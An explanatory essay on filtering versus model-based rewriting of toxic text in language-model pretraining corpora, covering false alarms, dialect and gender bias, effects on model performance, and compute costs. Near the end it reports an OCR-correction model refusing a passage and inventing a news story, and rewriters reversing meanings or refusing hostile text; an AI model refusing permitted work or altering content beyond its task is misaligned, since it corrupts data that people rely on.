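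Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1% are toxic. A classifier catches 90% of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Filtering out the flagged documents removes 9,000 of the 10,000 toxic documents, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. More than five in six of the discarded documents are harmless, because the corpus contains far more harmless documents than toxic ones.

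In general, if p is the share of toxic documents in the corpus, r the share of them that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless documents that it wrongly flags, then the toxic share of what it removes is

p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

The table keeps p at 1% and r at 90% and varies only f.

| Harmless documents wrongly flagged | Harmless documents removed | Toxic share of everything removed |
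|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 15% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 90% |

Even in the first row, the filter cuts the toxic share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1% and keeps 95% of the harmless documents. If the other 5% were removed at random, a model could learn almost everything in them from similar documents that remain. The loss becomes serious when the harmless documents removed are mostly one kind of text.

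*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found even more false alarms than in the invented example when it audited 975 web documents that a safety classifier had rated as severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severely harmful, and 61% were benign. Typical false alarms included domain ownership records, source code and safety data sheets, which list the hazards of products such as drain cleaner. The developers added a machine-written reflection to each flagged document instead of deleting it, so a false alarm did little harm. Deleting the flagged documents would have removed many useful safety warnings. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how much harmful text the classifier missed.

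### Long pages are the most likely to go

The C4 rule removes a whole page if it contains a single listed word, so longer pages are more likely to be lost. If one sentence in a thousand contains a listed word, and these sentences are scattered at random, a page of n sentences is kept with probability 0.999ⁿ. A ten-sentence answer about a leaking tap has a 99% chance of being kept, a forum thread of 500 sentences has a 61% chance, and a 2,000-sentence repair manual has only a 14% chance. The manual could be removed for one rude word even if it were the best plumbing text in the corpus.

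The published sizes of C4 fit this pattern. Dodge and colleagues released the corpus with and without the word-list rule. It has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (words and punctuation marks) without the rule, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The rule removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the discarded documents were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens compared with about 430 for those kept.

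Classifiers also tend to flag longer documents. In C4, Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high Perspective scores were 2.5 times as long as the average. In the Pile, a corpus that combines web pages with books, code and research papers, they were 3.5 times as long. The toxic documents also scored higher for text quality. Books probably account for much of this, since they are usually well edited but often contain swearing and sex.

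### Whose writing C4 lost

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 documents that the word list had removed and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, containing 31% of the documents, were mainly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

Among the identity terms tested, words for sexual orientations were the most strongly associated with removal. In a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", most were the kind of text that the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

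They also used a language model trained on 60 million tweets from known locations to estimate which variety of American English each document was in. The word list removed 42% of documents assigned to African American English and 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English.

The 42% is less certain than it looks. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 texts that the same model had assigned to the dialect. The readers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and names of musicians. However, Deas and colleagues also used a program that detects grammatical features of the dialect,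 such as the missing "is" in "he running", and every feature it detects was rarer after filtering. The list did remove this dialect disproportionately, though it's hard to say by how much.

The list seems to have partly worked, since the same readers judged more texts inappropriate or stereotyping in the unfiltered version of the corpus than in the filtered one. Even after filtering, they judged 28.9% of these texts inappropriate for a model to generate, often because the writers had disguised a listed word with asterisks or a misspelling. But the readers rarely agreed about which texts were inappropriate, so these figures are rough.

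### What the models lost

Missing text matters only if the model becomes worse at something. Researchers often measure this by the model's loss on a text of n words or word pieces:

loss = −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. The loss is lower when the model predicts the text better. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

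*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested methods for making an existing model, GPT-2, less toxic. All of them relied on comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, as toxicity classifiers do, though none filtered the pretraining corpus. One method steered the model away from wording that a classifier linked to toxicity. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

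Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to two biases in the labels. Annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for toxic language. Toxic comments also frequently target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the names of these groups with toxicity. A corpus filter based on such a classifier would have the same biases.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tested corpus filtering in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4, which had already been filtered with the word list, after removing more documents at three different Perspective score cutoffs. The last two columns of the table show the loss on documents with Perspective scores below 0.1 and on those with scores of 0.5 or more.

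| Threshold | Documents kept | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The increase in the last column isn't necessarily bad, since a chatbot has little need to predict insults well. The mildest filter produced more than half of that increase and hardly affected how well the model predicted the least toxic text. The strictest filter left the model about as good at predicting text overall as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Few developers would filter this heavily, because the threshold of 0.05 removed 78% of a corpus in which only 0.6% of documents had scores of 0.5 or more.

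Filtering also harmed the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. It raised the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on those about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted both about equally well. Among ethnic groups, it raised the loss most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also affected tweets in African American English more than those in White-aligned English, which were already easier for the model to predict.

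Longpre and colleagues tested whether filtering makes a model worse at useful tasks. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on differently filtered versions of C4, this time without the word list. They then trained each model further on question answering and compared it with the model trained on all the data. For comparison, they also tested a quality filter, which removes pages that don't resemble sources such as Wikipedia and books.

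| Filter | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Quality, mildest setting | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, third-strictest of four | 84% | +1.0% |
| Quality, strictest setting | 46% | +0.7% |

The losses from toxicity filtering are small, but they grow as the filter gets stricter. Longpre and colleagues suggest that having less training data may explain the losses. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the strictest quality filter removed more than half the data and the model still improved slightly. The toxicity filter seems to have removed text that was unusually useful for answering questions, which would fit with toxic documents being longer and better written.

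The models trained on heavily filtered text were also worse at recognising toxic language, even after further training on examples of it. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants a chatbot to moderate a forum. The model that did best at this task was trained on a corpus with the least toxic documents removed. Welbl and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. A toxicity classifier that used the internal representations of their model trained on the most heavily filtered text had an F₁ score of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the model trained on unfiltered text.

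### What newer filters remove

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so the losses may be larger or smaller in a chatbot built in 2026. More recent studies have examined the filters themselves without training new models on the filtered text.

Deas and colleagues compared how 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality treated web pages in African American English and in White-aligned English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English, so the problem extends well beyond one old word list. But the pages were selected with the same unreliable dialect model, and part of the difference may come from song lyrics and lists of search terms. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than lyrics or tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, so a web corpus would contain few of them even if the filter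 were fair.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages collected in August 2024. They looked at sentences that named people listed in the database Wikidata, and grouped those people by gender and by whether they were from Western countries, or from formerly colonised countries or minorities. The table shows the share of sentences that six of the filters removed.

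| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Small classifier trained on Jigsaw comments | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
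| Quality filter based on WebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The word list and the two small classifiers removed sentences about women at roughly two to four times the rate for men. Perspective removed very little, at almost equal rates for women and men, so bias against women isn't an inevitable result of toxicity filtering. The quality filters removed far more text than any toxicity filter, and they removed more sentences about men. Developers who want to preserve the range of facts, topics, dialects and groups in a corpus should therefore check the quality filters as well. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it provides little evidence about how filtering affects ordinary people's writing.

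For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences from the web. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by at least one of four pretraining filters. One classifier, used for the Dolma corpus, flagged a description of how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin. The 88.5% figure can't be generalized to everything these filters remove, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also disagreed with each other on 15% of their answers.

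The same study reports that, among sentences flagged by at least one of the filters, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages don't measure how often such sentences are removed from the web corpus as a whole. The filters also let hostile text through. In sentences that none of them had flagged, a newer safety model found 2,948 cases in its category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups.

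### When removal is the aim

Filtering has some advantages over rewriting, despite the documents it loses. It needs only a word search or a small classifier, which takes far less compute than rewriting every page with a language model. It also avoids the risk that a bad rewrite will add invented statements to the corpus. When a filter removes a harmless document by mistake, the developer can restore it if they kept the original.

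For some material, developers want to remove the content as well as the tone. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Rewriting the text in neutral language would not help here, because dangerous laboratory methods are usually written that way already.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each training document for technical terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. Documents with at least two of these terms go to a classifier, which estimates whether they contain the unwanted knowledge or only use the same vocabulary, as a page about vaccines might. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents did not reach the classifier, so the whole process took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

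O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered and unfiltered text. For the main part of training, they filtered with the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. For the final part, they compared the word list alone, which removed 9.4% of the documents, with the word list followed by the classifier, which removed 5%. Adding the classifier therefore saved almost half of the documents that the word list alone would have discarded.

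The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed biology, and the researchers saw no decline in unrelated abilities. The effect also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on that biology, whereas a few hundred steps can often remove safeguards added after pretraining. This durability matters most for models that anyone can download and modify. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

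The absence of side effects is compatible with Longpre and colleagues' results. Sensitive biology is a fairly narrow subject with its own vocabulary, so a filter can remove it without affecting much else. Rudeness occurs in text on every subject, so removing rude pages also removes the other information on them. A chatbot also needs to recognise insults, whereas it has little need to know how to make a pathogen more infectious.

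### What developers do in 2026

Developers still filter harmful text out of training data. In November 2026, the company Reflection released Beam, a model with 501 billion weights that anyone can download. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company filtered harmful content and personal information from the pretraining data. Reflection had 97 billion web documents after removing exact duplicates, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of them would discard almost a billion.

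Companies often disclose little more than this about their filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier examined 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their methods. The reports on GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, among others, did not mention filtering harmful text. In its report on Gemma, Google said only that it had used simple rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. Without the word list or the threshold, outsiders can't test whose writing the filters removed.

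Reflection tested a standard set of rules for removing low-quality web pages on the technical pages it had selected for training. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the text about mathematics, code and science, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Reflection therefore sorted pages by subject first and developed separate filters for each group. Developers could try the same with toxicity, for instance by setting a higher toxicity threshold for removing pages from repair forums, where a rude page is more likely to contain advice worth keeping.

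## How is a whole training corpus rewritten?

A developer can have a language model rewrite a repair manual that contains one rude word instead of removing the whole manual. The model may be the same one that softens single comments, but nobody can check all its output for a corpus with billions of passages. The developer therefore has to automate deciding which passages to rewrite and which version to keep, and has to pay for the computation. Published pipelines differ a good deal on all of this. One uses a small classifier to select the most toxic texts, and others rewrite everything they are given.

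### Scoring old books and newspapers

Arnett and colleagues designed their pipeline for the historical part of Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens described in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). The whole collection is out of copyright or openly licensed, and much of it is books and newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries, whose writers often took for granted views that now count as racist or sexist. Developers who filter out many web pages can usually collect more, but the supply of digitised newspapers from 1890 is limited, so Arnett and colleagues wanted to keep as much of the historical text as they could.

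People first scored 15 passages for five kinds of harm (violence and four kinds of prejudice), and the researchers compared three language models' scores with the human ones. Claude 3 Haiku refused more often than the others and tended to score too high, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores, so the researchers used it to score two million passages from 0 to 3 for each kind of harm. The sum of a passage's five scores determines what happens to it.

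| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0–3, with no single score of 3 | Keep it unchanged |
| 4–6, or a single score of 3 and nothing else | Keep it and add a content warning |
| 7–15 | Rewrite it |

Arnett and colleagues set these thresholds high to avoid altering historical texts without good reason. But because each kind of harm can contribute at most 3 points, a passage must be harmful in at least three ways to reach 7. A pamphlet calling for violence against an ethnic group could get 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6, so it would stay in the corpus unchanged, with a warning attached.

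Scoring everything with Llama would have been too slow. Llama took 3.43 hours to score 100,000 passages on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Arnett and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of Llama's scores. Celadon has about 140 million weights and does the same work in five minutes. At those speeds, scoring a corpus of two trillion tokens in 500-token passages would take about 3,300 hours of processor time with Celadon and 137,000 with Llama. By comparison, training the larger of Langlais and colleagues' two models on Common Corpus took 23,040 hours.

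Celadon, the faster classifier, misses some of the worst texts. On a test set, it gave the same score for race as Llama 95% of the time, but mostly because nearly all the passages scored 0. Llama gave 2,565 passages a 3 for race, and Celadon gave 544 of those (21%) a 0. Some of these may be Llama's mistakes, since its scores were not always sensible. For example, it gave the top score for violence to a story about police trying to prevent a terrorist attack.

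### Changing what the newspapers said

Llama 3.1 also writes the warnings and the rewrites. The prompt for a rewrite contains a description of the kinds of harm and instructions to stay as close as possible to the original style, tone, content and word choice, and to list every edit. If the model finds nothing toxic, it returns the passage unchanged, which gives some protection against Celadon's false alarms.

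The published rewrites don't stay as close to the originals as the prompt requires. One original is a newspaper column about a Black candidate for Congress, who said that a rival's supporters "stole votes cast for him". In the rewrite, they "mishandled" the votes. The model's list of edits includes this change, with the explanation that it reduced the tone of accusation. But the accusation was part of the election dispute, and reporting it wasn't toxic. The model also replaced "white republicans" with "the republican party", which hides the columnist's point that the party's white members were pleased to see Black politicians sidelined.

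The other example is an article about the American South after slavery. It complains that white people there refuse manual labour and leave all the work to Black people. The rewrite replaces the two groups with "wealthy landowners" and "laborers", so an article about race becomes one about class. A model trained on enough such pages would learn a false account of the period. The original wouldn't have qualified for rewriting under the pipeline's rules, since the human annotators and Llama both gave it a total score of only 2.

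Arnett and colleagues report that when a text contains nothing except a hateful belief, the model rewrites the whole text "in an anti-toxic manner". For example, "Plumbers from that country are all crooks" might become "Plumbers from that country are as honest as any others". Training on such rewrites could well make a model less prejudiced, but a developer who wants more text against prejudice could leave the original out and openly add new text, labelled as such.

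Arnett and colleagues didn't train a model on the resulting text, so nobody knows whether their mixture of warnings and rewrites makes a model less toxic. Langlais and colleagues trained two models on Common Corpus, but they describe using Celadon to filter the historical texts and don't mention rewriting. Their tests cover grammar and everyday reasoning, not toxicity.

### Rewriting 4chan

Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had a different purpose. They worked at Google DeepMind, and they wanted to make use of text that developers normally leave out of training altogether because it contains abuse or private information. They state the aim formally. For every text x in a dataset D, a generative process g should produce a new text y such that

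h(y) = 1 and Δ(x, y) is as small as possible

The function h is 1 if a text meets some criterion, such as being non-toxic, and 0 if it doesn't. Δ measures the distance between x and y. The new dataset consists of all the texts y. If x already meets the criterion, the best y is x itself, at distance zero, so an ideal process would leave harmless text unchanged.

The experiments only approximate the goal that the formula describes. Jiang and colleagues prompted a language model, Gemini Pro 1.5, to rewrite the text and kept its output. They didn't search for the smallest change or reject rewrites that failed a toxicity test.

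The experiment on toxic text used one message and one reply from each of 100,000 randomly chosen threads on /pol/, a political board on the website 4chan notorious for racist and obscene posts. Gemini was prompted to list any true facts in each pair, turn each fact into a question and answer, and then rewrite both messages in neutral words. The rewrite had to keep the facts, as much other detail as possible and the informal style, without adding any opinions.

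Rewriting lowered the average Perspective score of the messages from 0.19 to 0.13. For comparison, 100,000 conversations that Gemini generated about subjects such as geocaching and antique mirrors scored 0.14. The rewriting therefore removed about as much toxicity as Perspective could detect.

Perspective scores don't measure whether the rewritten messages keep their meaning, and some of the published examples don't. One user told another that "it's like you want to be swarmed by foreigners". In Gemini's version, the first user says that the second seems "concerned about immigration", which is nearly the reverse. Gemini also changed a civil message about electric motors. The user had written that diesel motors have more torque, "maybe in another few years", and Gemini added that the technology "is improving rapidly".

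The model can also preserve a false statement and make it look respectable. Another user wrote that England "has 49% leftists and no leftists voted for brexit". The model removed the insults around this claim and wrote that 49% of English voters "identify as left-leaning, and none of them voted for Brexit", which reads like a survey summary.

### What the model learned from the rewritten messages

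To test whether the rewriting preserved useful information, Jiang and colleagues made a quiz from 5,000 of the questions Gemini had extracted. They then trained Flash 8B, a smaller Google model, on the rewritten messages. It answered 92% of the questions correctly, more than before this training.

The result shows that a model can learn something from rewritten abuse, but the quiz is an easy test. The same model extracted the facts and rewrote the messages in a single response, so it was likely to keep the facts it had just listed. Many of the published questions require no knowledge of 4chan, such as whether California's weather is generally considered good, or which restaurant serves the Grand Slam menu. At least one fact is a misreading. A user had predicted that mining companies would move to Africa if Australia taxed them, but the quiz gives "Africa" as the place where such companies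 operate.

Jiang and colleagues also didn't train a model on the original messages, or on those left after filtering out the toxic ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting is better than these alternatives. Some of the quiz answers would probably still be in the filtered data, because many posts on the board are harmless. The results also don't include toxicity scores for the trained model's replies.

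By one measure, the rewritten messages were about as varied as the originals. Jiang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples from each dataset and measured how many two-word sequences a typical pair shared, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.0037 for the originals, 0.0038 for the rewrites and 0.012 for conversations that Gemini had invented. This is an advantage over asking a model to make up clean training data, since a model doing that keeps returning to the same subjects and phrases. But two random messages about different subjects share few phrases whoever wrote them, so the score would barely change even if rewriting had given every message the same polite tone.

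Another test suggests that at least some of the informal style survived. After training on the rewritten messages, Flash 8B wrote replies that Gemini failed to recognise as machine-written 31% of the time, up from 4% before.

### Hiding private names

Jiang and colleagues compared rewriting with removal for private information. They had a model invent 10,000 companies, each with a current chief executive whose name was public and a future one whose name was secret. They then trained small Gemini models to answer questions about the companies, using three versions of the data: the original, one in which a commercial service had redacted personal names, and one in which a language model had replaced the secret names with made-up ones.

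| Training data | Correct answers about public names | Correct answers about secret names |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The redaction service could detect names but not distinguish secret ones from public ones, so it removed them all. The language model used context to distinguish them, and the model trained on its rewrites kept about three-quarters of the accuracy on public names. Filtering with a word list can cause the same problem, such as deleting "bitch" from a page about dog breeding, and a rewriter could use context to keep the word.

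The analogy has limits. Redacting a name removes a word from a document, whereas the usual toxicity filters remove the whole document. The rewriter also replaced the secrets with false statements. In one example, it changed the incoming chief executive's name from Samuel Chen to Isabella Rodriguez. Inventing a name helps a developer keep a secret, but inventing details while removing insults would damage the corpus.

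### Using a hateful model to steer the rewriter

Shao and colleagues wanted good rewrites from models much smaller than Gemini Pro 1.5, a large commercial model. Small models tend to copy toxic words from the original. Their pipeline, Hierarchical Semantic-Preserving Detoxification (HSPD), uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights as the rewriter. They also train a toxic model with 0.5 billion weights on the hate speech to be rewritten. The two models share a vocabulary, and both predict each next word of the rewrite. As in MaRCo, if the toxic model gives a word a much higher probability than the rewriter does, that word is probably part of the abuse.

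This is a form of contrastive decoding, in which one model's predictions correct another's. The ordinary version rules out every word that the better model gives a low probability, then subtracts the weaker model's scores from the scores of the remaining words. Shao and colleagues found that this often led to incoherent rewrites. Their soft contrastive decoding lowers the scores of the most suspicious words and leaves the others unchanged.

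At each step the program measures the difference δ between the two models' probability distributions, and converts it to a number α between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

When the models agree, δ and α are close to 0 and little happens. When they disagree strongly, α rises towards 1. The program then calculates how much more probable each word i is according to the toxic model:

dᵢ = ln p_toxic(i) − ln p_base(i)

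It ignores words for which dᵢ is negative, because the rewriter likes them better than the toxic model does. Of the rest, it selects the k words with the highest values. If V is the number of words in the vocabulary, k is α · V, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of V/2. The new score of each selected word is

s′(i) = s_base(i) − α · |s_toxic(i)|

Here s_base and s_toxic are the two models' scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. A single number, α, controls both how many words the program suppresses and how strongly.

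Suppose the rewriter has copied "Only an" from the sentence about the tap and is choosing the next word. In this example, which uses invented numbers, it gives "idiot" a score of 6 and "amateur" a score of 5, so "idiot" is 2.7 times as probable. The toxic model gives "idiot" a score of 8, and δ is 1, which makes α about 0.41. If the program suppresses "idiot" but not "amateur", the score of "idiot" falls to 6 − 0.41 · 8, or about 2.7, and "amateur" becomes almost ten times as probable as "idiot". The resulting sentence, "Only an amateur unscrews a tap before shutting off the valve", is milder than the original but still insulting, which is a limitation of the method.

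Partly for this reason, the program doesn't rely on a single attempt. It writes three versions at each of six temperatures, which are settings that determine how readily a model picks less probable words. Low temperatures tend to give cautious rewrites that keep too much of the original, and high ones give freer rewrites that may drift away from it. The program scores each of the 18 versions y against the original text a:

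score(a, y) = λ · (1 − t(y)) + (1 − λ) · sim(a, y)

The toxicity t(y) comes from the Detoxify classifier, and sim is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the two texts. Shao and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which makes the score a plain average, and keep the version with the highest score.

Because the score is an average rather than a product, an unchanged insult or an irrelevant pleasantry can still get about 0.5. This doesn't matter as long as one of the 18 versions is good. If none is, the program still keeps the highest-scoring one, because it has no minimum score for keeping a text.

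### What happened to models trained on HSPD's rewrites

Shao and colleagues trained several existing models on the rewritten hate speech. They then gave each model the beginnings of texts, many of them hostile, about minority groups and had it continue each one 25 times. The toxicity probability is the chance that Detoxify rates at least one of the 25 continuations above 0.5. The table compares the original models with the best of three other methods and with HSPD. The last two columns show values before and after training on HSPD's rewrites. Variety is the number of different two-word sequences relative to the length of the output.

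| Model | Toxicity, untouched | Toxicity, best rival | Toxicity, HSPD | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 0.41 → 0.21 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 0.42 → 0.25 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 0.43 → 0.21 |

HSPD produced the least toxic model in every row, but perplexity rose, which here means less fluent output, and variety fell by about half. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by one to four percentage points. Shao and colleagues name conservative, template-like output as a limitation of the method.

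Several features of the test favour HSPD. Detoxify helped to choose the rewrites and then graded the models trained on them, so the models may have learned to produce whatever text Detoxify happens to score as non-toxic. HSPD's training texts were also about the same groups as most of the test prompts. Its lead was smaller on prompts about disabled people, a category the training texts did not cover. On those prompts, GPT2-XL had a toxicity probability of 0.19 with HSPD and 0.25 with the best rival, and with OPT-6.7B the rival did slightly better.

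The results also provide little evidence about pretraining, although Shao and colleagues present their method as a way to stop toxicity at its source. They took models already pretrained on ordinary web text and trained them further on just 640 rewritten texts. This changes how a finished model writes with little computation, but it doesn't show whether a model trained only on rewritten text from the start would turn out the same.

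It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from soft contrastive decoding. With GPT2-XL, a single rewrite per text from the prompt alone lowered the toxicity probability only from 0.54 to 0.48, and adding soft contrastive decoding lowered it to 0.26. With the three larger models, the prompt alone lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.25, which was most of the total reduction. On Llama 2, ordinary contrastive decoding lowered toxicity slightly more than the soft version, to 0.15 compared with 0.16, and produced more fluent text.

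The size of the rewriter also matters. When Shao and colleagues used a rewriter with 7 billion weights, contrastive decoding barely changed toxicity and made the text slightly worse. A developer with access to a good model in 2026 can probably skip the toxic model and put the effort into checking the rewrites.

Rewrites need checking because a bad one can still get a low toxicity score. HSPD reversed the meaning of one crude complaint, changing the writer's claim that foreigners annoyed him to say that they "just don't bother me". Another writer used an antisemitic slur to claim that Jews were in charge, and the rewrite dropped the slur but kept the conspiracy theory. The trained models also still produced hostile opinions in civil language. When Llama 2 received a statement that any woman who sleeps with a trans woman is gay and should admit it, one of its continuations was "that's how I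 see it", which Detoxify would have little reason to flag.

### What rewriting costs

Jiang and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, rewriting a dataset takes about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it. The figure follows from a standard approximation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and generating text takes about two. If a rewriter with M weights writes T tokens, and a developer then trains a model with N weights on them, the ratio is

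2MT / 6NT = M / 3N

Generating the rewrites takes one-third as much compute as training when the rewriter is as large as the model being trained. Reading the originals takes about the same amount by the same approximation, so the worst case may be nearer two-thirds.

A developer can reduce the computation needed by using a small rewriter and by sending it only the texts that a classifier has flagged. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights. The flagged share of 6% is roughly the same as in the earlier example, where 1% of the documents in the corpus were toxic.

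| Method | Cost relative to training |
|---|---|
| A rewriter with 100 billion weights rewrites everything | 33% |
| A rewriter with 8 billion weights rewrites everything | 2.7% |
| A rewriter with 8 billion weights rewrites the flagged 6% | 0.16% |
| A classifier the size of Celadon reads everything | 0.05% |

Even if we double the rewriting figures to allow for reading the originals, the selective method uses well under 1% of the compute needed for training. Filtering uses even less, because it needs only the step in the table's last row. But the extra compute isn't a strong argument against rewriting for a company training a large model. It matters more for someone training a small model, because the rewriter may be larger than the model being trained. The corpus also has to be rewritten only once, since later models can train on it too.

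Jiang and colleagues found that the smaller model, Flash 8B, was less precise than Gemini Pro 1.5 at removing private information and changed more harmless numbers by mistake. After training on 10,000 examples, Flash 8B did better than the larger model. They didn't repeat this with toxic text, where success is harder to define than it is for removing a passport number.

HSPD takes more computation than the size of its models suggests, because it writes 18 versions of every text. Its models have 3.5 billion weights in total, so this takes about as much computation as writing one version with a model of 63 billion weights. The larger model might well produce a better rewrite on its first attempt.

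Rewriting only the texts that a classifier flags also protects the rest from the rewriter's mistakes. Wrongly flagging a document does less harm than it would in filtering, because a careful rewriter would return most such documents unchanged.

### What a rewriter adds to a corpus

Unlike a filter, a rewriter can add text that was not in the original. In the corpus of old newspapers, one passage is a violent oath attributed to the Jesuits that ends with a chatbot's refusal, "I can't fulfill that request." The chatbot then describes the oath and offers to help with something else. Another passage is labelled as coming from old American newspapers but is about a young man who "has been radicalized online".

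Arnett and colleagues don't explain how these sentences got into newspapers that should be at least 80 years old. The sentences appear in the examples of scored passages, which had not yet gone through the toxicity rewriter. The most likely source is OCRonos, a language model based on Llama 3 that corrected scanning errors in the collection. Langlais and colleagues acknowledge that on badly damaged pages it can behave more like a rewriter than a corrector. If OCRonos is the source, a model meant only to repair spelling refused to continue at one point and made up a news story at another. A developer who asks a similar model to rewrite abuse should expect more refusals, because the material is more toxic.

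A developer can check for refusals by searching the rewrites for phrases such as "as an AI" and "language model". Shao and colleagues did this, read the matches, and found no refusals. This kind of search finds only text that sounds like a chatbot, so it would miss an invented news story or a reversed opinion.

The developer also has to decide what to do when the rewriter refuses a text. Leaving the refusal in the corpus teaches the model to break off in the middle of a newspaper column. If the developer drops the text instead, the pipeline filters out whatever the rewriter treats as most offensive. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) suggests which texts would be lost. Chen and Chen asked four models to polish people's messages before they were sent. Llama 3.1 8B declined to rewrite 7.5% of the messages in the toxicity test, almost all of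 them among the most hostile.

The messages that Llama did polish became hard to rank by hostility. Chen and Chen trained a classifier to rate hostility and compared its ratings with human ratings of the original messages. The rank correlation was only 42% as high on the polished messages as on the originals. Training a new classifier on polished text recovered only 39% of the loss, which suggests that mildly and extremely hostile messages had ended up with nearly the same wording. Polishing preserved the topic and general sentiment almost completely, however.

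These were messages that people might send to each other, and nobody trained a chatbot on them. Still, a corpus rewritten in this way would give a model few examples of the difference between irritation and hatred. Heavy filtering weakened models' ability to recognise toxic language, and heavy rewriting might do the same. How much of the difference in hostility survived depended on how much the rewriter changed. Qwen3-14B replaced only 10% of the words or word pieces and preserved nearly all the differences. That is a good reason to take the "smallest change" in Jiang and colleagues' formula seriously.

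Rewriting also removes unusual words that have nothing to do with abuse. The words that vanished from Shao and colleagues' hate-speech collection include "waterfall", "pillow", "brightly" and "informative", along with slurs and misspellings. Each probably occurred only a few times, and the rewriter happened to choose a different word. The loss is trivial in a small collection of hate speech, but in a large corpus rare words and spellings help distinguish the writing of one region or trade from that of another.

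The rewriting model may also add its own prejudices to the text. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, tested this by pretraining small language models from scratch on a corpus of about 100 million words of children's books, film subtitles and other everyday text. Classifiers had labelled 3.39% of its sentences toxic or hateful. In one version of the corpus, Llama 3.3 70B rewrote these sentences, and the researchers discarded the few it couldn't detoxify. In another, they deleted all of these sentences.

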